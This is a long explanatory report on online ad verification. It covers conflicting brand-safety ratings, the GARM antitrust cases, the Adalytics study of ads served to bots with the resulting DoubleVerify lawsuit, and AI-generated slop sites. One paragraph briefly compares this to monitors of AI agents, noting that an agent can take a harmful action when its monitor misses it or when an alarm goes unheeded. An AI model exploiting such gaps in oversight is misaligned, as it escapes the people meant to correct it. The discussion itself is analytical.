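The two best scores are based on only 7 and 12 flagged articles, so they may be due to luck. The hate speech result is more worrying, because brand safety tools exist partly to catch hate speech.

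No vendor was consistently stricter than the others. Oracle flagged the smallest share of articles overall, probably partly because it had a short list of categories. But when Oracle and DoubleVerify disagreed about a matched category, Oracle had flagged the article in 41 of 51 cases. Oracle and IAS disagreed 141 times. Only Oracle had flagged the article in 75 of those cases, and only IAS had in the other 66. IAS had rated 39 of its 66 as low risk, which many advertisers would accept. Treating low risk as safe would remove those 39 disagreements, but it would create new ones wherever Oracle had also flagged an article that IAS rated low risk.

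If two vendors give different answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. They have therefore made at least as many errors as they have disagreements, provided that the matched categories mean the same thing. Counting disagreements doesn't show which vendor was wrong, and it misses the questions that both got wrong.

The researchers had no set of correct ratings, but they read some of the disputed articles and found mistakes by all three vendors. IAS rated an article about an update to Samsung's Galaxy phones as high risk for drugs. Oracle labelled a New Yorker article about Black identity as crime. DoubleVerify did not flag an article on the exploding Hezbollah pagers for death and injury, although the article reported nine dead and 2,750 injured. The researchers picked out these striking cases, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

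IAS also gave ratings that seem to contradict each other. It flagged 179 articles for "adult", "sexual content" or both, but rated 155 of them safe in one of the two categories. Some of these differences are defensible, since a report on a rape trial has a sexual subject but isn't adult entertainment. It is harder to explain why IAS rated 11 articles as medium risk for "illegal and recreational drugs" but safe for "drugs".

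An advertiser can avoid conflicting ratings by using a single vendor, but it then has no second opinion to reveal that vendor's mistakes. Publishers can't limit themselves to one vendor, because the advertisers who might buy their space use different ones. A publisher that learned how to satisfy one vendor's classifier could still lose sales because of another's.

### The shared list of categories

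*Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* suggests that vendors may disagree partly because they have no common standard. The industry used to have one, the framework that the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) published in September 2020, but GARM closed in August 2024. It is doubtful that the framework helped much. The ratings conflicted even though the vendors had almost four years to adopt it and one group of IAS categories, which includes online piracy and sensitive social issues, looks modelled on it.

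A shared list of categories does not specify where a classifier should draw the line within each one. The framework excluded, for example, "insensitive, irresponsible and harmful treatment of debated social issues". Two careful editors could disagree about whether an article fits that description. Smith and colleagues therefore ask for definitions with concrete examples, a public set of human-rated articles, regular outside audits, explanations for each rating, and a way for publishers to appeal.

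The framework's history also made it vulnerable because competing companies wrote it together. Much of what is public about this comes from *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit in which eight states and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, accused three advertising agency groups of collusion. In April 2018 the six largest agency groups, which buy ads for many of the biggest brands, formed the Advertiser Protection Bureau inside their trade association. The bureau wrote the 2018 safety floor. One participant from the agency group GroupM complained that the bureau was like "a police force, but with no laws to apply".

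The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) set up GARM the next year, which gave the agencies a wider forum. All six groups joined, and GARM's 2020 framework stayed close to the agencies' own. The floor applied to every advertiser, so whether a category was on it mattered much more to publishers than which risk tier the category was in.

In June 2022 GARM added misinformation to the floor. People of all political views can agree that advertisers should not fund terrorism, but they often disagree about which news is false. According to the FTC, GARM's leader argued in 2021 for a definition that covered "willfully misleading" content, and mentioned how the conservative site Breitbart might use facts selectively. The FTC takes this as evidence that GARM meant to deny Breitbart revenue.

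### X's lawsuit and the advertisers' defence

X, formerly Twitter, sued the WFA and several large advertisers in August 2024. It alleged that they had used GARM to jointly withhold billions of dollars in advertising because they disagreed with X's content moderation, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). Webster (2024) reported that GARM announced two days later that it would halt its activities because it could not afford to fight the case. No court had yet considered X's claims.

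Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's lawsuit on March 26, 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). A company may stop advertising on a platform for almost any reason, so X had to show that the advertisers had agreed to stop together in a way that antitrust law forbids. Boyle found that X's allegations, even if true, did not amount to a violation. She wrote that the advertisers had not tried to control any market or to stop X from selling space to others. They "merely decided that they would not buy from X", as quoted in MediaPost's *Musk Taps Former U.S. Solicitor General To Represent X* (2026).

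The American Antitrust Institute, which filed a brief supporting neither side, distinguishes the court's finding that X had not alleged harm to competition from its finding that X had not suffered the kind of injury that antitrust law exists to prevent. The law professor John Yun disputes the finding on injury in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (2026), where he criticises the idea that a boycott must involve the victim's competitors. He argues that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a company for better terms, the harm falls directly on that company.

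Yun's argument fits X's claim that the advertisers used their combined spending to pressure it to change its moderation policy. But according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*, Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands say X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it. If each brand left for its own reasons, there was no boycott, even if they had all read the same GARM documents. It would take a trial to settle which account is true, and there has not been one because of Boyle's decision.

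X and the WFA settled on July 29, 2026. In their joint statement, the WFA (2026) promised not to restart GARM or form "a similar initiative". The organisation that wrote the standard has therefore given it up for good, although it won in the only court that had ruled on X's claims. The settlement did not end X's claims against the advertisers. MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reports that X has asked a federal appeals court to revive its case against ten of them, and that the US Department of Justice supports X.

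### The FTC's case against the agencies

The FTC's April 2026 complaint makes a different argument from X's, about competition between the agencies that buy ads for advertisers. In 2023 the six groups handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion in US media billings. The FTC accepts that advertisers need protection from unsafe pages, but it argues that agencies should compete to provide it. One might offer a cautious filter, while another might find cheaper space on pages that its rivals avoid. The FTC says the agencies escaped this competition by agreeing on a single floor, which left advertisers with worse tools and narrower reach.

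The complaint has a good deal of evidence that the agencies meant to act together. An executive of their trade association said in 2018 that "media agencies have to put competition aside" on safety. A GARM document from 2022 described the approach as "collaborate not compete on safety". In October 2021 GARM's leader reminded the agencies of the first rule of the secret society in Fight Club, which is not to talk about it. The FTC chose these quotations to support its case, but the last one is hard to read innocently.

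The evidence of harm is weaker. The FTC says conservative publishers suffered "dramatic declines" in advertising sales at about the time GARM was adding misinformation to the floor. The timing alone doesn't show that the new category caused the declines. Some advertisers may have wanted to avoid these sites anyway, in which case the agencies were doing what their clients wanted.

The agencies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so nobody has tested the FTC's theory against them at trial. They could have argued that common definitions also help competition. An advertiser can't compare two vendors' accuracy if "hate speech" means something different at each, and a vendor has little reason to improve if its customers can't see the improvement. That defence works well for terrorism or piracy, but less well for misinformation, where whoever writes the definition also influences which political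 outlets can earn money from advertising.

The FTC had already put similar conditions on Omnicom's purchase of its rival IPG in September 2025. In April 2026 it obtained orders against Dentsu, Publicis and WPP, which owns GroupM, and the FTC says the court approved all three. The FTC's *Notice of Related Case* (2026) shows that it brought its case against Havas, the last of the six groups, in June. The court approved that settlement too. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, has sued the FTC over the conditions on Omnicom, according to EMARKETER's *FTC settles with Publicis, WPP, and Dentsu*.

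### What the agencies may still agree on

The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) is narrower than the public argument about it. For ten years, Dentsu may not agree with other agencies to restrict business with a publisher because of the publisher's news or political or social commentary. It also may not use its own lists of outlets to steer clients' spending if those lists are based on political viewpoint, judgements such as "misinformation", journalistic standards set by a third party, or commitment to diversity. An advertiser can still order Dentsu to use such a list, but Dentsu can't offer that list to other clients.

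Dentsu must also accept a monitor for up to five years. It appoints the monitor with the consent of FTC staff, and its chief executive receives the monitor's reports. Dentsu also pays the monitor's salary, and in much of ad verification, too, the company being checked pays the checker. But the monitor also reports to the FTC every year, must have full access to staff and information, and can take complaints from outsiders. Except for serious misconduct, Dentsu can't dismiss the monitor without the FTC staff's consent, so it can't end the arrangement just because it dislikes the findings.

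The order appears to let the agencies agree on subjects such as malware and pornography, as long as they avoid news and politics. It does not bind DoubleVerify or IAS. It is unclear whether anyone will make such agreements. PPC Land reports that four days after GARM closed, GroupM told its business partners it would keep following GARM's standards. The FTC later used this as evidence that the collusion could continue. In February 2026 the agencies' trade association wrote that brand safety was not a current priority but might become one again if advertisers asked.

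Smith and colleagues suggest that advertisers and publishers could together demand that vendors comply with a common framework, and that vendors who refused might be forced out of the market. This recommendation is risky because the FTC had sued three agency groups for acting together on brand safety about six weeks before the paper was published.

Their proposal for a public set of human-rated articles looks safer. An advertiser could use it to measure each vendor's false alarms and misses without anyone having to agree on where to spend money. The human raters would still have to decide what counts as hate speech or misinformation, so the political dispute would remain. But they could publish their disagreements along with their ratings, and an advertiser could choose which raters to follow. The researchers say they are discussing with vendors how to build such a set.

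## The dispute over ads served to bots

The study that compared vendors' ratings of news articles had no correct answers to check them against. Vendors' verdicts on whether a visitor is a bot are easier to check, because some organisations send bots around the web for research or security and record every page the bots open. An outsider with those records knows that no person made any of the visits, so a vendor that labelled one human was wrong.

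Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published on March 28, 2025, used three such sets of records. Adalytics, which had tried to read companies' blocklists in page code in 2021, started the work after large advertisers asked it to look at their logs. Some of them were paying several million dollars a year for pre-bid filters against bots, yet the logs showed their ads going to visitors that openly identified themselves as bots. A few advertisers reportedly found that their ads had gone to a bot that their own verification vendor used to classify pages.

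### Three bots, one of them openly declared

Every request a browser makes includes a user agent, a short text that names the browser and the device. An honest bot identifies itself there. HTTP Archive, a project that records how web pages are built, puts the letters "PTST" in its user agent. The IAB Tech Lab, the trade body's technical arm, has had those letters on its list of known bots since 2013. HTTP Archive also runs its bot from Google's data centres, whose IP addresses Google publishes. A vendor can therefore recognise the bot from either public list, so its visits count as general invalid traffic.

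URLScan.io is a security service that opens suspicious web pages and records what they do. Adalytics wrote that URLScan's bot does not always declare itself. DoubleVerify (2025) replied that the bot presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser by default, and that it did so in every URLScan example Adalytics had published. URLScan's chief executive told DoubleVerify that announcing the scanner "would defeat the purpose of the tool".

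The remaining records came from a company that Adalytics agreed not to name. Its bot visits about seven million websites a month, mostly from data centres but occasionally through home internet connections. It too sends the user agent of an ordinary browser.

None of these bots was trying to make money from ads. But only HTTP Archive's consistently declared itself a bot, and DoubleVerify says URLScan supplied over 90% of the report's examples. Adalytics nevertheless called its work the largest analysis of "declared bot traffic" in digital advertising, and some of the press repeated the mistake. AdExchanger, for example, corrected an article that had said URLScan's bot usually identifies itself.

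### What the records contained

Ads from thousands of brands had reached the bots over at least five years. The advertisers included Procter & Gamble, Pfizer, the US Navy and the government's health insurance site, healthcare.gov. The Trade Desk's software had delivered the company's own ads to bots. Many of the companies that sold or bought the ad space had announced that they worked with HUMAN Security, another verification vendor, to screen out bots before bidding.

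The records also included some of the vendors' own verdicts on visitors. Some publishers load a tool from Integral Ad Science (IAS) that returns a field called "fr". According to IAS's public guide, the field is "true" if the visitor is invalid, for example a bot, and "false" otherwise. Adalytics counted how often the tool returned "false" for visits that Adalytics knew were from bots.

The rate for URLScan was 77%, in a sample from 2019 to 2024 covering more than 1,200 websites. For HTTP Archive, between 2022 and 2024, it was 16% in the report's results section and 17% in its summary. Adalytics doesn't explain the difference.

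The smaller number is more damaging. The 77% mostly reflects how well the disguise works, since a bot that poses as Chrome and keeps changing its address is hard to recognise. To catch HTTP Archive, IAS only had to look for four letters that appear on a public list, so it should almost never have failed. It also failed more often on some sites than on others. HTTP Archive visited the Washington Post's site every month from January 2022 to August 2024, and IAS labelled it human in 22 of those 32 months. That looks more like a fault in how the tool worked on that site than occasional bad luck, though Adalytics could not see the cause.

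Sometimes the tool returned both answers during a single visit. When URLScan opened a page of the Swiss news site 20minuti.ch in March 2022, the page queried IAS 57 times. IAS returned "bot" 40 times and "human" 17 times.

A test that uses only bots can measure misses but not false alarms. A tool that called every visitor a bot would get a perfect score, but publishers that relied on it would sell no ads. To judge whether 77% is a bad result or a reasonable tradeoff to avoid flagging real readers as bots, one would also need to know how often IAS makes that mistake, which these records can't show.

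Adalytics ended its report with a long list of caveats. It made no claim about how many ads go to bots overall, who was at fault or whether anyone had acted on purpose. It noted that a vendor might identify a bot correctly and another company might then ignore the result. But its summary began with advertisers' logs and invoices, which it said "suggested that advertisers were billed" for ads shown to declared bots. It added only near the end that advertisers might not have paid for some of those ads. A busy reader could easily conclude that the vendors' filters don't work and that their customers pay for ads shown to bots as a result.

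### How the same events give several failure rates

IAS, DoubleVerify and the Media Rating Council (MRC) all disputed the report within weeks, but much of what they wrote did not contradict Adalytics's observations. The two sides were often describing different stages of the process. A bot costs an advertiser money only if it is not stopped when the vendor checks for bots, when the vendor's verdict is sent to the buyer's software, when the buyer decides whether to buy the ad, or when the final bill is calculated.

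In a made-up example, bots make 1,000 visits. The vendor recognises 900 of them before the auction. The demand-side platform (DSP) can look up that verdict for 800, and the advertiser has turned the filter on for 600 of these, so the DSP declines to bid on those 600. On each of the other 400 visits, the bot gets an ad. The vendor then checks those 400 impressions with the fuller information its tag has gathered, recognises 360 as invalid and removes them from the count. The advertiser may have to pay for the remaining 40.

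Protection fails 40% of the time if you count ads and 4% if you count bills, while the vendor's own miss rate before the bid is 10%. Adalytics mostly counted ads, and DoubleVerify's main response was about bills.

### Whether the vendors recognised the bots

DoubleVerify reviewed the report's 115 example ads and found no trace of its own tags in 62, so those can't be used to judge its accuracy. Another 10 were so old that it no longer had the data. It matched the remaining 43 to its records and says it identified every one as invalid after the ad ran. Its main claim, that it detected all "eligible" impressions, therefore rests on 43 examples, or 37% of the total, and no outsider has the records needed to confirm it.

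DoubleVerify fairly complains that Adalytics blurred the distinction between general and sophisticated invalid traffic, but its own account is also somewhat inconsistent. It argues that URLScan resembles sophisticated traffic and says it often classifies the bot that way. Yet it had classified nearly 80% of the matched impressions as general invalid traffic, which it calls the appropriate category for URLScan.

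In the case of HTTP Archive, DoubleVerify says it ran tests after the report and caught 100% of known bots once the ads had been served. It also says that pre-bid filtering, when customers switch it on, reduces known bots from less than 1% of impressions to less than 0.03%. It estimates that technical limits let general invalid traffic through the pre-bid stage in fewer than 0.3% of impressions. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 26 billion ads DoubleVerify measures in a day, it could mean up to 78 million ads a day.

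Integral Ad Science gave a vaguer answer. It says it classified URLScan's visits as general invalid traffic, sophisticated invalid traffic or "reduced value inventory", a label for traffic that may not serve the advertiser's interests. To avoid false alarms, it waits until visits from an address reach some threshold before confirming fraud. This helps to explain the 77%, because the count starts again whenever a bot moves to a new address. The company says it flagged HTTP Archive's traffic as general invalid traffic, but doesn't say how often, or why its tool returned "false".

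IAS also objects that outsiders can't read its final verdict from the page. It made a similar objection in 2021, when Adalytics was guessing what undocumented labels meant, but this time Adalytics relied on IAS's own guide. IAS may well have reached a different verdict later, but the publisher had to decide whether to show an ad while the page was loading, and IAS's answer at that point was "human".

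The MRC, which had not audited that IAS tool, defended the vendors' checks on ads already served. *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (Media Rating Council, 2025) explains that the MRC's yearly audits test whether accredited vendors apply the list of known bots, including HTTP Archive's entry, to the ads they measure. But the MRC had not tested Adalytics' individual examples, and it urged the vendors to share what they knew about each one. It also acknowledged that a "material amount" of sophisticated invalid traffic very likely goes undetected.

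People in the trade were less sure that detection had worked. AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* draws on more than a dozen of them, mostly anonymous. A former IAS employee claimed to have seen the company run its bot detection on only half of traffic. The MRC says that none of the invalid traffic services it accredits uses sampling, so either the employee was wrong or the sampling happened outside the audited services. A bot detection specialist thought that neither sampling nor deliberate testing could explain errors over three years, and called the episode "a detection failure."

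### Whether the verdict reached the buyer's software

Even a vendor that recognises a bot can't itself stop the bid. As the Media Rating Council describes the process, vendors use tags to observe bots on pages and in ads, then compile what they learn into lists of suspicious addresses, user agents and device identifiers. A DSP or a seller's platform checks each new visit against those lists. The DSP may compare all of these details, some or none. The standard protocol for ad auctions recommends that sellers pass on the visitor's user agent and internet address, but doesn't require it.

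This could explain how a bot that announces itself with "PTST" in its user agent still gets an ad, if the DSP never checks the user agent. One buyer told AdExchanger that The Trade Desk's system could not accept or refuse an impression in real time based on its user agent. Other buyers shared screenshots of The Trade Desk offering an IAS filter that supposedly worked at the "user-agent level". If both accounts are right, some advertisers were paying for a check that could not work as described, and they and IAS might not have noticed.

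DoubleVerify acknowledges that some buying platforms don't support filtering by user agent. It found nine examples where the platform lacked this feature or had not turned it on. It says other signals usually make up for the gap, and that its filter still avoids over 99% of general invalid traffic on one leading platform without the feature. The internet address should have been enough to identify HTTP Archive's bot, since its Google address is as easy to look up as its name.

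Several of AdExchanger's sources suspected that companies hesitate to refuse all visits from data centres because some people browse through a virtual private network (VPN), which replaces their home IP address with one in a data centre. Others suspected that the companies used outdated tables of IP addresses. In one case, a URLScan bot in an Australian data centre received a Hershey's ad aimed at someone in Wilmington, Delaware. The bot's IP address had not been a US address for nearly three years.

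### Whether anyone acted on it

In April 2023 URLScan opened a page on TripAdvisor's Singapore site. Integral Ad Science's tool flagged the visitor to the publisher as a bot, but an Air New Zealand ad still appeared. The company says it only gives publishers the ability to block invalid traffic, and they choose whether to use it.

Buyers have the same choice. DoubleVerify reviewed the 27 examples from 2024 and says pre-bid filtering was off in all of them, either because someone was testing a campaign or because the advertiser had disabled it. Many ads carried the label "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance", which Adalytics took as a sign that the advertiser was paying for the filter. DoubleVerify replied that the label is the DSP's code, and that in at least one case the advertiser had neither switched on the filter nor paid for it. An outsider can't tell from such a label whether the filter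 failed or wasn't used.

The MRC goes further and argues that buyers may have good reasons not to block. It requires accredited vendors to check every impression for general invalid traffic after the ad has run, and to remove what they find. It doesn't require pre-bid filtering, and its standards advise caution with it. Suppose a fraudster runs thousands of bots, each disguised slightly differently. If some of them stop receiving ads, the fraudster can compare them with the rest to find and fix what gave them away. If the ads keep coming and the vendor removes the impressions later, the fraudster learns much less. Early blocking also keeps the bots out of the post-serve reports, so an advertiser may not find out which sites attract them.

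The argument is serious for bots in disguise, but it does little to excuse ads shown to HTTP Archive, which doesn't disguise itself. The MRC partly concedes this, writing that a DSP, a seller's platform or even a publisher could use the public lists of bots and data centres itself, probably with minimal risk. Its broader worry is that companies often make a single decision about all invalid traffic, so a harmless bot could reveal something about how they detect the dangerous ones.

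The Media Rating Council also suggests that some companies may judge a visit invalid, serve the ad anyway to avoid tipping off the bot, and then discount it. It says this may account for "a large majority" of what Adalytics saw, but gives no evidence of how often it happens. The bot specialist who spoke to AdExchanger similarly suggested that The Trade Desk's ads for itself could have been a cheap way to run code on a suspected bot and learn to recognise it. That can't explain why the bots also received ads for the US Navy. A former IAS employee added that a vendor would need its customers' agreement to use their ads this way, and knew of no contract that mentioned it.

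Some publishers block declared bots. When Adalytics set its browser to imitate HTTP Archive, the sites of Reuters and the Wall Street Journal blocked it, as did several run by the Arena Group. The New York Times and Washington Post sites showed it ads. The Arena Group told Adalytics that bots usually make up 25% to 30% of its visits and sometimes more than 40%. A publisher that blocks bots gives up selling ads on a large part of its traffic, at least in the short term.

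Because detecting a problem and acting on it are separate steps, a third-party monitor that detects problems well may still not prevent harm. An AI agent might carry out a harmful action because its monitor missed the problem, or because the monitor raised an alarm that nobody had set up the system to act on. The company would need to retrain or replace the monitor in the first case and change its own procedures in the second. Someone who sees only the harmful action can't tell which failure caused it.

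### Who paid

DoubleVerify calls it an "incorrect premise" that advertisers pay for general invalid traffic, because it removes those impressions from the billable counts it gives them. That protects an advertiser only if the DSP and the publisher base their bills on the vendor's count. Depending on the contract, they may instead charge once the DSP wins the auction. The Media Rating Council (MRC) says it has no insight into billing and that its audits don't cover it. The MRC can therefore confirm that a vendor applied the list of known bots to its count, but not that any advertiser was billed less as a result.

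Customers have more to do when the invalid traffic is sophisticated. The law professor Tushnet writes in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* that DoubleVerify notifies the advertiser, which can then ask the publisher for its money back. Jay Friedman, who runs the advertising agency Goodway Group, told AdExchanger that a vendor might refund its own fee, but the advertiser would still have lost what it spent on ad space and data.

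Adalytics offers little evidence that advertisers paid for ads shown to bots. It says data from advertisers suggest that some did, but it doesn't show the invoices or say how much they paid. Documenting one case well would require the log of an ad served to a known bot, the vendor's verdict on that ad, and the final invoice after any credits. Few advertisers could assemble these records from aggregate vendor reports and short-lived DSP logs, and Adalytics says some brands and agencies never get detailed logs.

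### DoubleVerify v. Adalytics

Adalytics sells a service that competes with the vendors it investigates, so it is not a neutral party. DoubleVerify's *Setting the Record Straight*, published before the report came out, points out that Adalytics calls itself an "Ad Quality Platform" and argues that readers should treat Adalytics's studies as marketing. Adalytics has since developed closer ties to the industry it criticises. In September 2026, BidSwitch, which routes ad traffic between more than 200 platforms, began offering its sellers free Adalytics audits, according to Rijo's *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* (2026).

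This interest is a good reason to distrust how Adalytics framed its findings. It matters less for the findings on HTTP Archive, because those records are public and anyone with the skill can search them for the same ads and verdicts. DoubleVerify rightly complained that outsiders can't repeat the work on the unnamed company's bot.

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in federal court in Maryland in May 2025. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Sues Adalytics, Jury Trial Demanded* reports that it demanded a jury trial and did not specify damages. It accused Adalytics of defamation, false advertising, injurious falsehood, unfair competition and interference with its business relations. It mainly argued that Adalytics had ignored post-serve filtering, and so gave the false impression that DoubleVerify's services were ineffective and that its customers routinely paid for bots. DoubleVerify said that its share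 price fell and that its staff had to spend time answering worried customers. Senator Mark Warner had asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice to investigate whether verification vendors misrepresented their ability to detect bots.

Adalytics asked Judge Theodore Chuang to dismiss the case. MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit* reports that Adalytics called the suit a large company's attempt to shut down criticism protected by the First Amendment, and argued that researchers should settle such disputes in public debate. Adalytics said its report concerned only pre-bid services, as the title made clear, and "never states or implies" that DoubleVerify's customers paid for particular ads shown to bots. That denial is hard to reconcile with the report's opening remarks about invoices. According to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over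 'Bot' Report*, DoubleVerify answered that the statements at issue were verifiable facts, not opinions, and that Adalytics had published them on a website where it promotes competing products.

On April 27, 2026, Chuang let most of the claims go ahead. He had not yet heard evidence and had to assume that DoubleVerify's factual allegations were true. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* quotes his finding that a reasonable reader could plausibly take the report to imply that the pre-bid filters don't work and that customers face unwarranted charges as a result. He dismissed only the claim about business relations, because DoubleVerify had not identified a specific relationship that the report affected, but he allowed DoubleVerify to try again.

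Most of the statements that DoubleVerify challenged were not literally false, even by its own account. DoubleVerify says in its complaint that its pre-bid service stops 99% of general invalid traffic, and so concedes that some ads reach bots. Its defamation claim therefore depends on what the report implied. Tushnet explains that Maryland law makes such claims hard to establish when the stated facts are true, because the wording must suggest that the writer intends or endorses the false implication. Chuang pointed to the sentence about logs and invoices, which readers could fairly connect with DoubleVerify, and to Adalytics' claim that it could tell from code which brands had paid for bot avoidance.

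Adalytics's disclaimers were too general to protect it. They warned readers not to draw conclusions about fault, cause or scale, but did not specifically disclaim the implication that DoubleVerify's customers pay for ads served to bots. A plain paragraph on post-serve filtering would probably have helped Adalytics more than all the disclaimers. It also hurt Adalytics that it had allegedly sent a draft to journalists without ever asking DoubleVerify for comment, and that DoubleVerify had published its side two months before the report. Chuang did not accept that the report was protected scientific opinion, partly because Adalytics had published it on its own website without peer review.

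He had doubts about DoubleVerify's case too. Part of its argument depends on customers who run ads without its pre-bid service, but DoubleVerify had not alleged that it has any material number of them. He found its allegations about what Adalytics knew and intended sufficient but not "overly compelling". Chuang also remarked that the report read more like an analysis than an attempt to sell something. He let the false advertising claim proceed because DoubleVerify had alleged a commercial motive, and cited a statement on Adalytics' website that it publishes such work to attract new clients. MediaPost notes that to win, DoubleVerify will have to prove that Adalytics issued the report to promote its own products or services.

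No later ruling seems to have been reported, so the main claims appear unresolved. Anyone who publishes tests of a commercial monitor, including a monitor of AI agents, could face a similar suit even if every fact they state is accurate. DoubleVerify's new owner, Nielsen, may prefer to settle. If the case continues, each side can demand documents from the other, and the court may see both the invoices behind Adalytics' claim and DoubleVerify's records of the same ads. A settlement would probably keep both private.

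## AI-generated junk pages that pass the quality checks

The argument over bots was about whether vendors' tools gave wrong answers, but advertisers can also waste money when the answers are right. A July 2026 analysis found that AI-generated junk pages did slightly better than ordinary pages on two of the trade's standard checks, and earned a "premium" grade more than 70% of the time. The analysis was by the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), the Association of National Advertisers (ANA, a US trade body) and Fiducia, which processes advertising records.

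### What counts as slop, and how much there is

After consulting vendors, TAG (2026) defined "AI slop" as AI-generated content that is mass-produced mainly to make money, with little or no human input, originality or value to an audience. The definition excludes automatic box scores, articles that a person has edited and added to, and AI products such as the chatbot service Character.AI. Because using AI doesn't by itself make a page slop, someone has to judge the page's value to an audience, which is harder than detecting that a machine wrote it.

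The analysis applied two methods to ad purchases from the first quarter of 2026. DeepSee, which had a co-author on the study of vendors' news ratings, classified whole sites, covering $33.97 million of spending. Another company, Mobian, evaluated individual pages as a browser displays them, using data that covered 4.45 billion impressions and $14.84 million of spending. Mobian made more than 30,000 evaluations, and people verified the pages it flagged.

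The page-level method put slop at 1.3% of spending on the open web (ordinary websites, not social platforms or apps), with a 99% confidence interval of 0.98% to 1.56%. The site-level method gave 2.4%, well outside that interval. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because the interval covers sampling error but not a classifier's mistakes or a different definition of slop. A site-level method counts every page on a bad site, including any decent ones. And if people at Mobian checked only the flagged pages, they could remove false alarms but not find misses, which would lower Mobian's estimate.

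*AI Slop Is Fooling Advertisers' Verification Tools* (Ostwal, 2026) reports that Mike Zaneis, TAG's chief executive, said "billions of dollars" could be at stake, without explaining the figure. That amount is only just possible. ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) cites an estimate of $88 billion for the worldwide open-web market in 2022, and 1.3% to 2.4% of that is $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

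The average is also a poor guide to any one advertiser's exposure, because slop's share of spending ranged from 0.11% to 13.84%. Known publishers had almost no slop, while about one impression in 27 on unknown sites was slop. An advertiser could avoid most of it by refusing all unknown sites, but it would turn away 26 other impressions for each one of slop, and small publishers would lose revenue.

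### Sites made for advertising

TAG found that 88% of slop also belonged to an older category, made-for-advertising (MFA) sites. Their owners buy visitors cheaply, usually through clickbait ads on other sites, and try to earn more by showing those visitors many ads. Digiday suggests thinking of MFA as the business model and slop as the content.

In 2023 ANA found that 21 large advertisers were giving made-for-advertising (MFA) sites 15% of their open-web spending and 21% of their impressions. Four trade groups then published a definition. According to ANA's *Leading Trade Groups Define “Made For Advertising” Websites* (2023), an MFA site usually combines some of five traits: a high ratio of ads to content, ads that refresh rapidly, a large share of visitors the site paid to attract, generic articles, and a poor template design.

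Respectable publishers can run such pages too. Adalytics' *Does Forbes operate “made for advertising” pages and transact mis-declared ad inventory?* describes a part of Forbes's site, closed to the public in April 2024, where a reader could see more than 200 ads in a single session, compared with about three to ten in an article on the main site.

ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) reports that MFA sites took only 0.4% to 0.6% of spending in 2025, then rose to 1.1% in early 2026. TAG calls the slop figure comparable to that 1.1%, but if 88% of slop is MFA, slop on MFA sites alone would take between 1.1% and 2.1% of spending, at least as much as the benchmark reports for all MFA sites. The mismatch is probably because the benchmark's 1.1% is a share of spending that also includes streaming television and apps. Websites received 42.3% of the benchmark's spending, so if nearly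 all MFA spending is on websites, it would be about 2.6% of website spending.

### How slop compared with clean pages

| Measure | AI slop | Clean pages |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid traffic | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Viewability | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Cost per thousand quality impressions | $7.08 | $6.15 |
| Sites built from a template | 30.0% | 1.2% |

Viewability is the share of measured ads that had enough of their area on the screen for long enough that someone could have seen them, whether or not anyone looked.

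The differences in the first two rows are small. Invalid traffic is rare on both kinds of page, and a 2.3-point gap in viewability would hardly matter to a buyer, so neither measure gives a buyer a reason to avoid slop. The premium grade is hard to interpret because TAG's announcement doesn't define it or report how often clean pages received it. The meaning of "clean" is also unclear. Business Insider's *Now that’s what I call an insight* (2026) explains it as media that is measurable, fraud-free and viewable, but by that definition the clean pages' viewability would be 100%.

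The $7.08 price needs the most careful reading. TAG uses a measure called TrueCPM, which ANA defines as the cost of a thousand impressions that are measurable, viewable, free of fraud and not on an MFA site. That definition should exclude most slop, so either TAG dropped the MFA condition for this comparison, or the $7.08 covers only the 12% of slop that isn't MFA.

TAG also says slop sold for higher prices because it scored well. But at the same ad price, better scores lower TrueCPM, because more of the impressions count. Slop's higher TrueCPM could mean that advertisers bid more for it or that vendors' tags could measure less of it. The announcement doesn't include the raw prices, which would settle the question.

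### How a worthless page passes

A network that DoubleVerify calls AutoBait shows how these sites work. Its operators accidentally left their instructions to the AI model in the code of more than 200 sites, where Nagornov, Geles and Bader found them (*DV Exclusive*, 2026).

Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that many of the operators' web addresses had belonged to real sites whose registrations had lapsed, including that of a financial blogger who died. These addresses came with a history and some visitors.

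The AI model then wrote slide shows, with the most shocking slides first. Each slide cost about four cents to generate, so the longest articles, at 56 slides, cost about $2.24. Each slide could hold eight banners, so a visitor who clicked through to the end would see 448 ads, and more in practice because the banners refreshed every few seconds. At $3.58 per thousand ads, the average open-auction price in ANA's benchmark, 448 ads would cost advertisers $1.60. Even after fees, the revenue from a few such visitors would cover the cost of the article, though AutoBait's ads may have sold for less.

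Buying visitors is the main cost for most MFA sites. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes networks that attract people with ads featuring AI-generated women. These networks drew over two million visits a month in early 2026.

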